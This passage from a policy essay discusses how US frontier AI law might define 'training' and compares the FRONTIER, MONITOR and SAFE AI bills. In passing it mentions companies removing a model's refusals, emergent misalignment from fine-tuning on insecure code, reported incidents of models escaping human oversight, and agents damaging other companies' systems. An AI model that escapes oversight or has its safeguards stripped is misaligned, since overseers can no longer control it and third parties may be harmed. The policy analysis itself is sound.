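Staying below the compute threshold would not exempt anyone, because compute is only one possible warning sign. A company that spent 50 cents deliberately removing a regulated model's refusals would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had addressed the risk, perhaps by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

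Fine-tuning on insecure code is a harder case because the company might not have intended to affect the safeguards. But the research on emergent misalignment is public, so a regulator could argue that the company had reason to expect problems. Published findings could widen the test in this way without any change to the law. A company that avoids both the research and the testing can still plead ignorance, so the rule would need to cover what a competent developer should have known.

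### Objections from open-source developers and safety groups

For developers who publish their weights, putting the duties upstream is the hardest part of this plan to accept, because they cannot vet everyone who downloads the weights, monitor later fine-tuning or withdraw access. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of their suggested duties would be impractical for open models. A law that imposed them anyway would in effect ban the publication of any model it covered.

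If regulation applies to whoever controls the weights, a university that fine-tunes a downloaded model would have duties, while a bank that makes the same change through an API might have none. Williams and colleagues note that people could see this as unfair to open models. The difference is partly justified because the original developer can withdraw the bank's version but not the university's.

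One of their exemptions would ease the problem. If the original developer shows that a model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed, people who modify it could be exempt from these duties. Smaller open models would probably qualify, but the most capable ones might not. The disagreement over those is really about whether anyone should publish their weights.

Other critics think voluntary guidance and waiting for harm are far too weak. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), advocacy groups asked for binding government safety standards and for mandatory independent evaluations before a company deploys a model, even internally. They cited incidents, some involving cybercrime, in which models had escaped human oversight. Under their approach, safety obligations would need to apply before a model is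 released.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction create AIs above a specified level of capability. A safety obligation based on this definition would apply before the model exists, so a regulator would need to forecast capability or limit the compute and other resources that produce it.

### The federal bills

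Three serious frontier AI bills were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main trigger | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Being a large frontier developer, in the version introduced in July | Independent organisations |
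| MONITOR Act | Release, which needs prior approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Deployment inside or outside the company, with possible limits on capability growth | Government evaluators |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. That version would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Attaching obligations to large developers avoids most questions about adaptation methods, but it would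 miss small companies that modify models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act amounts to a licensing system, and licensing depends heavily on what counts as a new release. Cursor has updated its Composer model as often as every five hours. If such a model needed a licence, approving each update would be unworkable, but a single approval could soon apply to a model no longer in use. One possible solution is the FDA's system of approving a plan for future changes.

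Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment, which is close to what the advocacy groups requested.

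The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this power, together with a power to require human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability growth could treat all adaptation methods alike, but only if the tests did. Suppose that the limit is 10 points a year on some index, and that a company gains 6 points from new weights and 6 from new tools:

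> tested without the tools: 6 points, within the limit
>
> tested with the tools: 12 points, over the limit

CAISI would therefore have to fix the tools, prompts and reasoning time used in each test, or companies could choose the conditions that suited them.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Because the action triggers liability, developers would be liable whether the behaviour came from training or from a prompt. Liability would still depend on whose model it is. If a bank trains an adapter and the resulting agent damages another company's systems, the bank and the original developer may each blame the other.

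Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Passage is far from certain for any of the three. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

### Drafting the definition

If lawmakers define the trigger with a closed list of methods, such as "pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning", a company can know in advance whether it has a duty. But such a list goes out of date quickly. This one omits merging and would probably miss an adapter that a hypernetwork generates, so it would encourage companies to adopt the methods it leaves out.

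An open test, such as "any change that materially affects capabilities or safety", covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Adams and colleagues give a related example from definitions of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, policymakers revised definitions that were based on what AI systems can do, but the technology-neutral definition in the Algorithmic Accountability Act needed no update. However, an open test creates the same uncertainty as "substantial modification" in the AI Act, though examples in the law itself would reduce it.

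Whether a definition uses "means" or "includes" can decide a case. "Means" normally makes the definition complete, while "includes" leaves room for things the definition does not mention. In California's AB 2013, training "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning". If the word were "means", a literal reader could conclude that pretraining did not count.

A definition that uses "includes" carries the opposite risk, that it will cover too much. A 2018 US defence law uses the word to introduce five descriptions of artificial intelligence, which Adams and colleagues consider broad enough to capture nearly any intelligent system. Such breadth may suit a department planning its budget, but a company facing fines needs to know what the definition excludes. A court might also limit an "includes" clause to things resembling its examples. If every example of training involved gradient updates,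 the court could decide that merging was too different to count.

Lawmakers can also let an agency update the definition. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a market of independent verifiers, but his objection to fixed rules applies equally to definitions.

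Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Adams and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that Congress can no longer leave the definition to agencies after that decision. But the decision does make it risky to leave "training" vague and hope that judges will accept the agency's reading.

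If the agency has express power to change the definition, a new administration could narrow it, and a company might find halfway through a project that its method now counts as training. Congress could require public notice and exempt work that had already begun, or it could let the agency add methods but not remove them. Allowing only additions would prevent the agency from weakening the law by removing methods, but companies would have to keep filing reports about methods that had turned out to be harmless until Congress removed them from the list.
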